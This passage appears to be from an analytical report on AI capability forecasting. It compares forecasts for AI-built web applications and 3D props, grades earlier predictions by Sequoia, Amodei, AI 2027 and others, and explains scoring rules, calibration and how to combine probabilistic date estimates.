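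Each author then weighed the three methods using a fuller model and gave an overall forecast. These dates assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

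The forecasts give almost the same earliest plausible date, but their latest plausible dates differ by 40 years. The medians alone omit most of this disagreement.

By November, the August dates already looked too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's October assessment of Anthropic that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Such an AI should also be able to replace the programmers, so Halstead's and Lifland's August medians for Automated Coder don't fit their newer forecast.

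The group wants frontier AI development paused or slowed, and short timelines support that case. But it publishes the model, so critics can enter their own numbers.

Automated Coder requires far more than the software reference question does. The company's engineers maintain huge private codebases, run experiments on thousands of processors and decide how systems should fit together, often over months. The reference question covers one small web application at a time, of a kind that thousands of programmers have built. A vendor can also prepare standard tests and security rules for such applications, but not for most of the work at an AI company.

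The definition is less demanding than it sounds, however. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with both engineers and AI, 60 with AI alone and 10 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the milestone, even though the engineers still add 40 units. Its AI could also make serious mistakes that the remaining researchers catch. A shop owner has no researchers to catch them, so even Automated Coder wouldn't guarantee that 90% of her orders would be secure, though it would make that much more likely.

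### Wagers, promises and open questions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, has bet on a task similar to the one in the software reference question. In 2022, he offered to bet that AI in 2029 would still be unable to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language specification or by working with a non-expert user. A later bet, with the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, includes the same task among ten and runs to the end of 2027. Neither bet gives a probability for the programming task alone, and Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic at stake.

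The customer is much the same as in the reference question, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard. If bugs occur independently, a 10,000-line program needs an average rate below one bug per 95,000 lines to have a 90% chance of containing none. Claude Opus 4.7's best versions of gotree, which failed one rare test out of 2,001, would not qualify. An otherwise sound application with a misaligned button or a clumsy error message would still meet the reference question's standard, so that standard could be met years before Marcus lost either bet.

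Elon Musk made the best-known dated promise for games, that his company xAI would release an AI-generated game by the end of 2026. He has a commercial interest in promoting xAI. His promise also sets no limit on how much of the generated work people may repair, so an on-time release would show little about whether generated props work without an artist.

The heads of AI companies have made broader forecasts, which Gizmodo collected in 2025.

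| Speaker | Forecast | Deadline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | "we will have" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AGI | End of Donald Trump's presidential term | "probably" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | "100%" |

All three men run companies that gain customers and investors when people expect rapid progress, which is a reason to discount their confidence. But they also see models before release. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that their recent forecasts were only a little too early.

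Forecasts this broad are hard to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a test for Anthropic's official prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027. It lists several abilities, including automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood would count the prediction as false if AI clearly has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. If the prediction comes true, AI will almost certainly be able to build a small web application, but if it proves false, the reference question will remain open.

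The forecasting website Metaculus has a narrower question open. *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* uses the same task length and success rate as LEAP but counts only Anthropic models of about the same scale as Claude Opus 4. A much larger model could reach eight hours without resolving the question, so the date will be more useful for judging when long tasks become cheap than when they first become possible.

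### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different thresholds, which can be compared by converting each milestone to an 80% time horizon. Correctly building a small web application that takes a professional 40 hours, 90% of the time, corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 108 hours if success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5. In April, Kokotajlo's median requirement for Automated Coder was one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The trend dates start from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and assume that the horizon doubles every 131 days.

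| Milestone | 80% horizon needed | Date on the trend | Forecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's software question | 8 hours | November 2026 | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030 |
| Software reference question, without the security test | About 108 hours | March 2028 | None |
| Automated Coder | About 2,000 hours | September 2029 | November 2027 to January 2030 |

Different thresholds don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts, because LEAP's median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks later than Kokotajlo expected it to replace every programmer at an AI company. The forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will last. The LEAP medians imply that it was about to slow sharply, while Kokotajlo expects it to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The evidence since May favours the faster forecast, at least for tasks that a program can check.

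Optimistic forecasts can still be too early. In May, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 455* that Cotra thought tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 were not unreasonable. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the forecast was Cotra's. Starting from 40 hours in November and doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach 100 hours in April 2027, a few months late. That error would be much smaller than the error in a median forecast of 2030 for something that may already have happened.

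None of this transfers easily to 3D. Respondents to the 2023 survey came from general AI conferences and one machine-learning journal, not from computer-graphics conferences such as SIGGRAPH, and LEAP's four groups of experts don't include artists or game developers. Economists and policy researchers have useful views on how fast firms adopt tools, but few of them can tell whether a generated chair has usable topology. Technical artists would be better placed to predict when generated props will no longer need repair. But most of the artists in GDC's survey thought generative AI was harming their industry, and that view may make them slow to expect it to work.

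## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters disagree by years about when AI will master software, and their past predictions can help readers judge whom to believe. Most old predictions about AI are too vague to check, but one from 2022 gives specific years for both software and 3D content.

### What Sequoia Capital expected of 2025

Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published the essay *Generative AI* in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT came out. The essay includes a chart forecasting what AI would be able to make and when. The partners called the dates from 2025 onwards "just a guess".

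| Product | 2023 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | More programming languages and more industries | "Text to product (draft)" | "Text to product (final)", better than full-time developers |
| Video, 3D and games | Basic or first-draft videos and 3D files | "Second drafts" | "AI Roblox", with games and films as "personalized dreams" |

The 2025 forecast for code was very accurate. People who couldn't program were using products such as Lovable to turn descriptions into web applications, and *From Autocomplete to Autonomy* (Shah, 2025) ranked Lovable as the fastest-growing subscription software in history. The word "draft" was also accurate, since early in 2026 the best models delivered an application that passed every test in only 8.8% of cases.

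The "second drafts" forecast is harder to grade, because almost any improvement on a first attempt would count. It fits the 3D generators of 2025, which made textured objects that an artist could repair. It also fits video. *Dream machine* (2026), an account of AI in the creative industries, describes OpenAI's Sora 2 as impressive on single clips, but reports that most of the working filmmakers its author knows use the model less than its fame suggests.

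It is too early to judge the 2030 forecasts. For code, the rough estimate made earlier was that about 28% of the best models' applications would be both complete and secure, which is short of a final product, but more than three years remain. The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) summarised the 2030 forecasts for code, language and images as AI either largely replacing human labour or comprehensively complementing it. These outcomes are very different, since the second could happen with every programmer still employed.

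A small AI version of Roblox, a platform where people make games and play each other's, arguably exists already. Astrocade, a platform for making games with AI, has 5 million monthly users and 75,000 games, according to *Investing in Astrocade* by dcahn, one of the company's investors. Its users play games 140 million times a month, an average of 28 times each.

The "personalized dreams" are further off. Roblox (2026) announced in June that the founders of the start-up Morpheus AI were joining the company to help combine its game engine with video models. It described this work as building the "foundational layers" of photorealistic multiplayer games. Google's Genie 4 keeps a generated scene coherent for at most two minutes.

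In *Generative AI's Act Two*, Sequoia Capital reviewed its forecast after a year and decided it had been too slow. But the partners remembered the forecast as more cautious than it was. They recalled expecting to wait "nearly a decade" for intern-level code, Hollywood-quality video and natural-sounding speech, but their original chart had put draft software products only three years away. It had put software better than a full-time developer's, which is far beyond intern-level code, eight years away.

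They were also quick to declare the outcome, citing a company's synthetic voices and an AI film festival but nothing on code. Hollywood quality had not arrived in 2023 if filmmakers were still using the best-known video model sparingly in 2026.

### Few 3D and game forecasts can be graded

Sequoia's essay originally contained another 3D forecast, which no longer appears in it. In a copy of the original English text, republished by 虎嗅网 on 28 September 2022, the partners expected "foundational 3D and video models in the next 1-2 years". Google researchers posted DreamFusion, which makes 3D objects from text, the next day. In January 2023, *ChatGPT is not all you need* (Gozalo-Brizuela and Garrido-Merchán, 2023), a survey of the field, listed both DreamFusion and a text-to-video model, Phenaki.

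The forecast was therefore at least a year too slow. Sequoia's website now has a different sentence in its place, saying that research organisations are releasing such models "as we speak", so anyone grading the current version would find no error in it.

The partners also wrote that making riggable models from plain language was "probably a long way off". They gave no date, so the forecast can't be scored strictly, but it looks too pessimistic. Less than four years later, Tripo AI's system was producing rigged objects from typed requests in front of an audience. It is unknown whether those rigs were good enough for a game, and the forecast could still be defended if "riggable" is taken to mean production-ready.

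David Holz, the head of the image-generation company Midjourney, made a more precise forecast in October 2022. According to The Decoder, he said that AI could produce content in real time, at 30 frames per second, in as little as two years. On 31 October 2024, Decart released Oasis, a game generated entirely as video. In Sequoia Capital's *Decart's Dean Leitersdorf on AI-Generated Video Games and Worlds*, the company's chief executive calls it the first video model to run in real time. Oasis ran at about 20 frames per second, so Holz was almost exactly right about the date but a little too optimistic about the speed. He also forecast that consoles would generate whole game worlds in ten years, which gives that prediction until 2032.

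The other forecasts for games are either not yet due or impossible to grade. In Sequoia Capital's *Roblox's Stef Corazza*, Corazza predicts that within five years AI will restyle a game's graphics instantly without changing the objects underneath. In *Roblox CEO Talks AI Game Generation, Child Safety, And Virtual Cash Allowances* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Roblox's chief executive, David Baszucki, says he wants AI to create full experiences as well as objects. Kantrowitz's summary was that this may "soon" be possible, which sets no deadline and so can't be proved wrong. Elon Musk's promise of an AI-generated game comes due at the end of this month.

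None of these forecasts includes a success rate or covers topology, materials or repair time. The 3D reference question has no track record. Forecasts about games may soon be easier to score. *AAAWorld* (2026), a paper on how far AI is from generating a big-budget game from one prompt, cites at least five recent tests of AI-written games.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He added that it might be writing essentially all of the code within 12 months, or by March 2026.

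Redwood Research judged in late 2025 that Amodei's 90% forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, and in October 2025 he said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. Redwood Research thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, and a larger share of their throwaway scripts.

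| Whose code | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Google, according to Shah | September 2025 | Over 25% |
| Committed code at Anthropic, according to Redwood Research | Late 2025 | Probably over 50% |
| All GitHub commits, counting only Claude Code | February 2026 | About 4% |
| Pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied | April 2026 | About 90% |

These figures measure different things, and the GitHub figure excludes every other AI tool. But they are enough to reject the forecast for the software industry as a whole, since one of the world's largest software companies was far below 90% in September 2025. At the company that He and colleagues studied, which had ordered its engineers to use AI heavily, the forecast came true about seven months late.

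Adoption is also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Suppose a tenth of the world's new code comes from firms where AI writes 90% of it, and AI writes 25% everywhere else. The overall share would be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 25%, or about 32%. An executive who deals mostly with those firms could honestly believe that 90% was close.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress. According to Sequoia's 2022 essay, GitHub's Copilot was already writing nearly 40% of the code in projects where programmers had installed it, when it mostly completed lines and short functions. Redwood Research cites reports from Anthropic's employees that Claude sped them up by 20% to 40%, while AI was writing much of their code. With that speed-up, the same work takes only 17% to 29% less time. Even if AI had written 90% of the code, as Amodei predicted, programmers would still have had most of their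 work left to do.

Anthropic's larger forecast, of very powerful AI by early 2027, depends on measurement in the same way. Redwood Research worked backwards from it to a schedule. AI would need to speed up research engineers by a factor of 1.8 in March 2026, almost three in June and about five in September, and replace them almost entirely by December. Anthropic's employees put the speed-up at four in April, which is ahead of that schedule, but Kokotajlo put it at two in August, which is well behind. The employees' estimates may well be too high, because the open-source developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Kokotajlo's figure is probably the better guide, and it suggests that the forecast will fail.

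### Forecasts of test scores

Test scores are much harder to dispute. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified. They projected how models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons would rise with their release dates, then estimated the benchmark score each rating implied. They had tested the method by predicting the scores of older models from still older ones.

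Pimpale and colleagues forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% and agents with a simple scaffold would score 54%. The first forecast was too high, as the best reported score was 80.9%. The second was much too low, as the best models reached about 74% with a minimal scaffold. The researchers had expected careful engineering around the model to add 33 points, but it added about seven, because models could by then do much of what scaffolds used to do for them.

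OpenAI later found flaws in about 16% of the problems. If those flaws made the problems unsolvable, a model could legitimately have scored at most about 84%, so the 87% was also too high. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% later in 2026, so the forecast was off by months rather than years.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, made a bolder forecast in April 2025, predicting a score of 85% on the same benchmark by the middle of that year. The best score that August was 74.9%, and models were still below 85% early in 2026, so the forecast was more than half a year too early. In February 2026 the scenario's authors graded all of their 2025 predictions and found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

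If progress had stayed at 65%, the scenario's superhuman coder, due in March 2027, would arrive in about March 2028:

23 months / 0.65 ≈ 35 months after April 2025

But the correction would probably have been a mistake, because progress sped up in 2026. By August, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone had moved earlier, to November 2027.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon, by contrast, were too low. In late 2025, Redwood Research estimated that the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported both for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, more than seven months early.

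*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the forecast she made on 14 January 2026. The long-run trend pointed to a 50% horizon of slightly under 20 hours at the end of the year, but recent progress looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

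Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

Part of her reasoning was that very long projects break into shorter ones. An hour spent debugging a failing test is hard to divide, but people can split a month's work on a shop website into parts such as the checkout and the stock list. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by giving the pieces to other agents, and its time horizon would rise sharply. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

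The year isn't over, but Cotra's January forecast looks too low and her February forecast too high, by about the same amount. The horizon was reportedly about a working week in November, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 52 hours by 31 December. That is 1.1 doublings above her January median and at least 0.9 doublings below her February guess. METR's tasks may not measure such long horizons properly, as Cotra expected, but the November figure comes from a task set extended to measure them.

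Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay from early 2026, used the older doubling time of seven months and expected agents to work "reliably" on day-long tasks by 2028. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the best models may have reached that level in November. If it means 99%, they can probably manage only tasks that take people minutes, and the 2028 forecast could still be about right.

### Who underestimated AI

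The largest check of past forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants gave probabilities for many future events, including scores on three AI tests and the date when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute compared the forecasts with events in 2025.

| Outcome by 2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
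|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these four outcomes a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts' median forecast for that was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

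All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the participants made one large mistake rather than four. None of the outcomes involved programming or 3D. The superforecasters have done better since. Their 2026 median for AI that handles eight-hour software tasks was two years earlier than the experts' and closer to what has happened.

### Early on tests, late in industry

The claim that AI changes industries later than executives promise is fairly well supported, more so than the claim that it passes tests sooner than forecasters expect. Amodei's forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole even though AI could write most kinds of code, because programmers had to start using it and their employers had to reorganise around it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar error in 2016 when he said that people should stop training radiologists. AI did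 get much better at reading scans, but that is only part of a radiologist's job.

Forecasts of AI capabilities erred in both directions. The tournament's participants, Redwood Research's trend line and Cotra's January median all underestimated progress, while *AI 2027* and Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for the best agents overestimated it. The direction of the error depended more on when the forecast came due than on the kind of test. The two overestimates were for scores in 2025 or at the very start of 2026, whereas progress in 2026 beat even forecasts that allowed for some acceleration. This fits METR's estimate that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025. A forecaster who had responded to the overestimates for 2025 by predicting slower progress would have done worse in 2026.

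People also remember some kinds of forecast better than others. Amodei's 90% forecast is famous because it was bold, had a short deadline and missed. Any researchers who predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing a third of the code by autumn got no headlines. *From Today's Code to Tomorrow's Symphony* (2024) also got less attention. It imagines a programmer's day in 2030, when AI automatically finds bugs and vulnerabilities and recommends how to handle them. AI was already doing this on a large scale in 2026, so the forecast was too cautious, but few people will ever mention that.

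During a period of progress, forecasts that were too slow are also overrepresented among those already known to be wrong, because they can fail before their deadlines. If a score reaches 60% in March, a forecast of 50% by the end of the year is already known to be too low, but a forecast of 90% can't fail until December. Cotra's January median looked likely to be too low within weeks, but her guess of over 100 hours will stay formally open until the end of the month.

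The tournament and the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues suffer least from these problems, because the forecasters fixed their questions in advance and their results were published or checked regardless of how they turned out. One predicted slower progress than occurred, and the other erred in both directions. With so few independent cases, the record is a better reason to keep wide error bars on the software reference question than to move the date in either direction. The case for a later date than the technology alone suggests is stronger for the usage question, which depends on thousands of small firms changing what they buy.

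## How to make and calibrate a near-term forecast

A forecast for the reference questions should give dates with probabilities. Forecasters have standard methods for setting the range of these probabilities and for checking how good they are.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened, so the same forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two scores differ most when a near-certain forecast fails. Raising a wrong forecast from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes the Brier score, but it raises the logarithmic score from 4.6 to 6.9.

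Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof that her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what she states, and the first is zero only when p = q. If she believes 70% but states 90% to sound bold, she expects to score 0.25 instead of 0.21. The expected logarithmic score has the slope (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), so its minimum is also at p = q. If the score were the absolute distance between p and y, she would do best by rounding 70% up to 100%.

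Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. They also describe a score suited to forecasts of a date, which takes the squared error in the forecast probability that the event will have happened by each possible day and adds up these errors. A forecaster who names a single day with certainty and is off by ten months scores ten months. She would get a lower, and therefore better, score by spreading her probability sensibly around that day.

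Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of events that happen 5% of the time, where a forecaster who always answers 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475. A forecaster who always answers 50% on coin flips gets 0.25, though neither knows anything beyond the average rate.

### How many forecasts a calibration table needs

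A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. To check this, she groups her resolved forecasts by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. This invented example has 120 forecasts. The last column shows the range where the share that came true should fall 95% of the time if she is well calibrated.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Expected range |
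|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 15% | 1% to 19% |
| 30% | 30 | 33% | 14% to 46% |
| 70% | 30 | 57% | 54% to 86% |
| 90% | 20 | 70% | 77% to 100% |

Only the last row is clear evidence of overconfidence. The 70% row looks bad too, but 30 forecasts are too few to rule out bad luck.

The standard error of each share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of forecasts in the group. Measuring the 70% group to within ten points, or two standard errors, takes about 81 forecasts, so a table with five groups needs roughly 400. With fewer, even the choice of groups can change the result. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven groups, and gets three very different pictures. The paper's remedy is to merge neighbouring groups wherever events became rarer as the stated probability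 rose, so that the groups depend on the data.

A useful forecaster needs to be calibrated and also to separate events that happen from events that don't. Someone who forecasts the average rate for every question is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score covers both qualities, because it equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the questions, plus the calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate the two kinds of event.

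A forecaster can build a calibration table from smaller questions that resolve within weeks, such as the next model's score on a named test, but not from two questions that may resolve in 2028 or later. At 15 questions a month, collecting 400 would take a little over two years.

### Using past misses to set the range

A trend line gives one date, and its fit to past data usually makes that date look more certain than it is. Backtesting gives a better idea of the error. The forecaster hides the recent data, fits the trend to the rest, predicts the hidden data and records how far off the predictions were.

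Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each forecasting method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the best models, the method they later used typically missed by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for a curve fitted directly to scores by release date. Some of the test windows were only two months long, so these results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead.

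For longer forecasts, the record of earlier predictions can fill the gap. The useful quantity is the actual wait divided by the predicted one.

| Forecast | Months predicted | Months taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, progress during its first ten months | 6.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 90% on SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 17 at most | 1.3 |
| Remote Labor Index, July trend extended to 41.3% | 5.5 | 4 | 0.7 |
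| Cotra, 24-hour time horizon | 11.5 | about 7 | 0.6 |
| Redwood Research's trend, 16-hour time horizon | about 14 | about 6 | 0.4 |

The typical miss, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of about 1.7. If future misses are similar, the actual wait has an 80% chance of being between about half and twice the predicted wait. An event predicted in 10 months should therefore have a range of 5 to 20 months.

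That rule rests on fewer than five independent pieces of evidence, because the last three of the five rows all reflect the same speed-up in 2026. Benchmark scores aren't independent either. When a company releases a better model, scores rise together on coding, mathematics and office work. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and in its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

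If n measurements all correlate with each other at ρ, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 are worth about 1.3. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlation, and errors in forecasts may be less closely related than rankings are. But even at 0.4, ten benchmarks would be worth only 2.2. Someone who sees ten trend lines reach 90% in 2027 has learned little more than someone who sees two. A test of image-to-mesh generators, which few coding benchmarks resemble, would add more than an eleventh coding test.

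### Pooling opinions

Combining several people's forecasts usually helps, but random errors push a plain average of probabilities toward 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that this happens because nobody can give a probability below 0% or above 100%. The median doesn't have this problem, and an average of the log odds arguably doesn't either.

If three people give an event probabilities of 2%, 10% and 60%, the plain average is 24% and the median is 10%. Averaging the log odds and converting back gives 13%. If the first person had said 0.01%, the log-odds average would have dropped to 2.5% while the median stayed at 10%. The median is therefore safer for a large group of unfamiliar forecasters, but the log-odds average makes better use of forecasts from a few people known to be careful.

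Weighting forecasters by track record makes sense only when their records are long and cover the same questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over a prediction market takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. Most AI experts have far fewer, so equal weights are a reasonable default until they have more, though it helps to leave out people whose forecasts have been clearly poor.

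Metaculus's contests between people and AI show how much that last step can matter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Each bot is an AI model with software that searches for news and produces a forecast. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

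| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus also found in the spring that the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 spring questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

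Other tests support this. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), eight leading models forecast past events using only material published before those events. Without search, all eight did worse than the market consensus, but with search, the best matched it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July.

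Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these contests use short-term questions. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has a stake in the answer, and its remark that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" doesn't match the 2026 results. But the main objection holds, because Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months and nobody has tested bots on events three years away. A small team of good bots with access to search is a cheap and credible source of forecasts for next spring's benchmark scores, but there is no comparable reason to trust its date for when shop owners will stop hiring programmers.

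### The software question worked through

The software forecast has three parts: the wait until AI products build applications that work, any further wait until those applications are also secure, and the adoption lag. The answer to the reference question depends on the first two, and the answer to its usage version depends on the third. All waits start on 5 December 2026.

Three trends are relevant to the first part. On *Vibe Code Bench*, the share of applications passing every test rose from 8.8% for the top five models in March to an estimated 54% for the best model in November. If that rise continues on the logit scale, the share would reach 85% in April 2027. If the buyer's fault reports then led to repairs of two thirds of the failures, 95% would work. If their trends also continue, the Remote Labor Index would reach 90% in August 2027, and METR's time horizons give a date between October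 2027 and March 2028. These dates are about four months, nine months, and ten to 15 months away. The median is nine months, and applying the rule from past misses gives a range of roughly five to 18 months.

There is no security trend to extrapolate, so the pace of improvement has to be assumed. About 95% of working applications would have to be secure, up from about 52% when the model is given a one-sentence security instruction. If the odds of secure code grew as fast as the odds of success on SWE-bench Pro did, this would take about nine months, as long as the first part of the forecast, and so add no delay. At half that pace, it would take 17 months and add eight. Half is a judgement, chosen because vendors have less incentive to fix flaws that customers rarely notice.

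| Part | 10% | 50% | 90% | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications work | 5 months | 9 months | 18 months | Three trends and past misses |
| Further wait for security | 2 months | 8 months | 20 months | Judgement |
| Product meets the reference question | 7 months | 17 months | 38 months | Sum of the two |
| Adoption lag | 8 months | 16 months | 34 months | Fast and slow paces; middle is judgement |

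Adding the columns is correct only if the two technical parts speed up and slow down together. That is roughly what to expect when the same models drive both. If the parts move together less closely, adding the columns makes the range too wide. The forecast gives a 10% probability that an AI product will meet the criteria in the reference question by July 2027, 50% by May 2028, and 90% by February 2030. The remaining 10% includes the possibility that none ever does.

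A quick check helps to catch forecasts that contradict themselves. Smoothing between these dates gives a 70% chance within two years. If the chance were the same in every month, the probability for one year would be

1 − √(1 − 0.7) ≈ 45%

The forecast is only 30%. The difference is defensible because the secure share still has a long way to rise, so success in the first few months is very unlikely. The same difference would be hard to defend if the pass rate were already at 88%.

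The adoption lag depends on different things from the technical wait, such as how often a shop orders new software, so the two are unlikely to both be short. Their 10th percentiles therefore shouldn't be added to get the 10th percentile of the total. A small table can replace a simulation. It lists five equally likely values for each wait, the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, and adds each pair to give 25 equally likely totals.

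| Months until product is ready | Lag of 8 | Lag of 12 | Lag of 16 | Lag of 22 | Lag of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 29 | 41 |
| 12 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 34 | 46 |
| 17 | 25 | 29 | 33 | 39 | 51 |
| 24 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 46 | 58 |
| 38 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 60 | 72 |

The third-lowest total, 20 months, marks 10%; the thirteenth, 36 months, marks 50%; and the twenty-third, 58 months, marks 90%. This gives a 10% chance that, by August 2028, a quarter of small firms with new web applications will be using ones whose code no person has edited. The chance rises to 50% by December 2029 and 90% by October 2031. The median total is three months longer than the sum of the two waits' medians because the long waits are further from the median than the short ones. Using only five values per wait leaves out the extremes, so the true range is somewhat wider.

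### The 3D question worked through

For 3D, only models that write Blender scripts have a usable trend. The two extrapolations for edits to existing objects reach 90% in April and September 2027. On the larger tasks that Fang and colleagues tested, where the best model met every criterion 42% of the time, the same recent pace gives October 2027. The median wait is again nine months, with a range of five to 18 months. This forecast covers only what people can see in pictures.

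The further wait for clean topology, texture maps, materials and collision shapes is mostly guesswork. In CGTrader's survey, about one in six buyers who had apparently tried generated models was satisfied with them, which gives a crude starting point. If one prop in six is acceptable now and the odds improve at the recent Blender pace, reaching 90% takes 20 months. At half that pace, it takes 40. The central estimate is 24 months, closer to the faster pace, because crates and lamps are easier to make than much of what those buyers wanted and scripts can build simple props from tidy shapes. The further wait is then 15 months, with a range of three to 40.

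The central value for the adoption lag is 34 months, the slow pace. The range of 12 to 72 months is a judgement that allows for small studios switching quickly and large ones waiting until they finish their current games.

| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software product meets the reference question | July 2027 | May 2028 | February 2030 |
| A quarter of small firms' new web applications | August 2028 | December 2029 | October 2031 |
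| 3D generator meets the reference question | August 2027 | December 2028 | October 2031 |
| A quarter of new props in commercial games | June 2029 | January 2032 | August 2035 |

The medians for the two products are only seven months apart, but the software date has much better support. For props, one test with a few hundred requests could move the date by a year.

### Which inputs move the median

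Changing one input at a time shows which judgements matter most.

| Change | Product median | Usage median |
|---|---|---|
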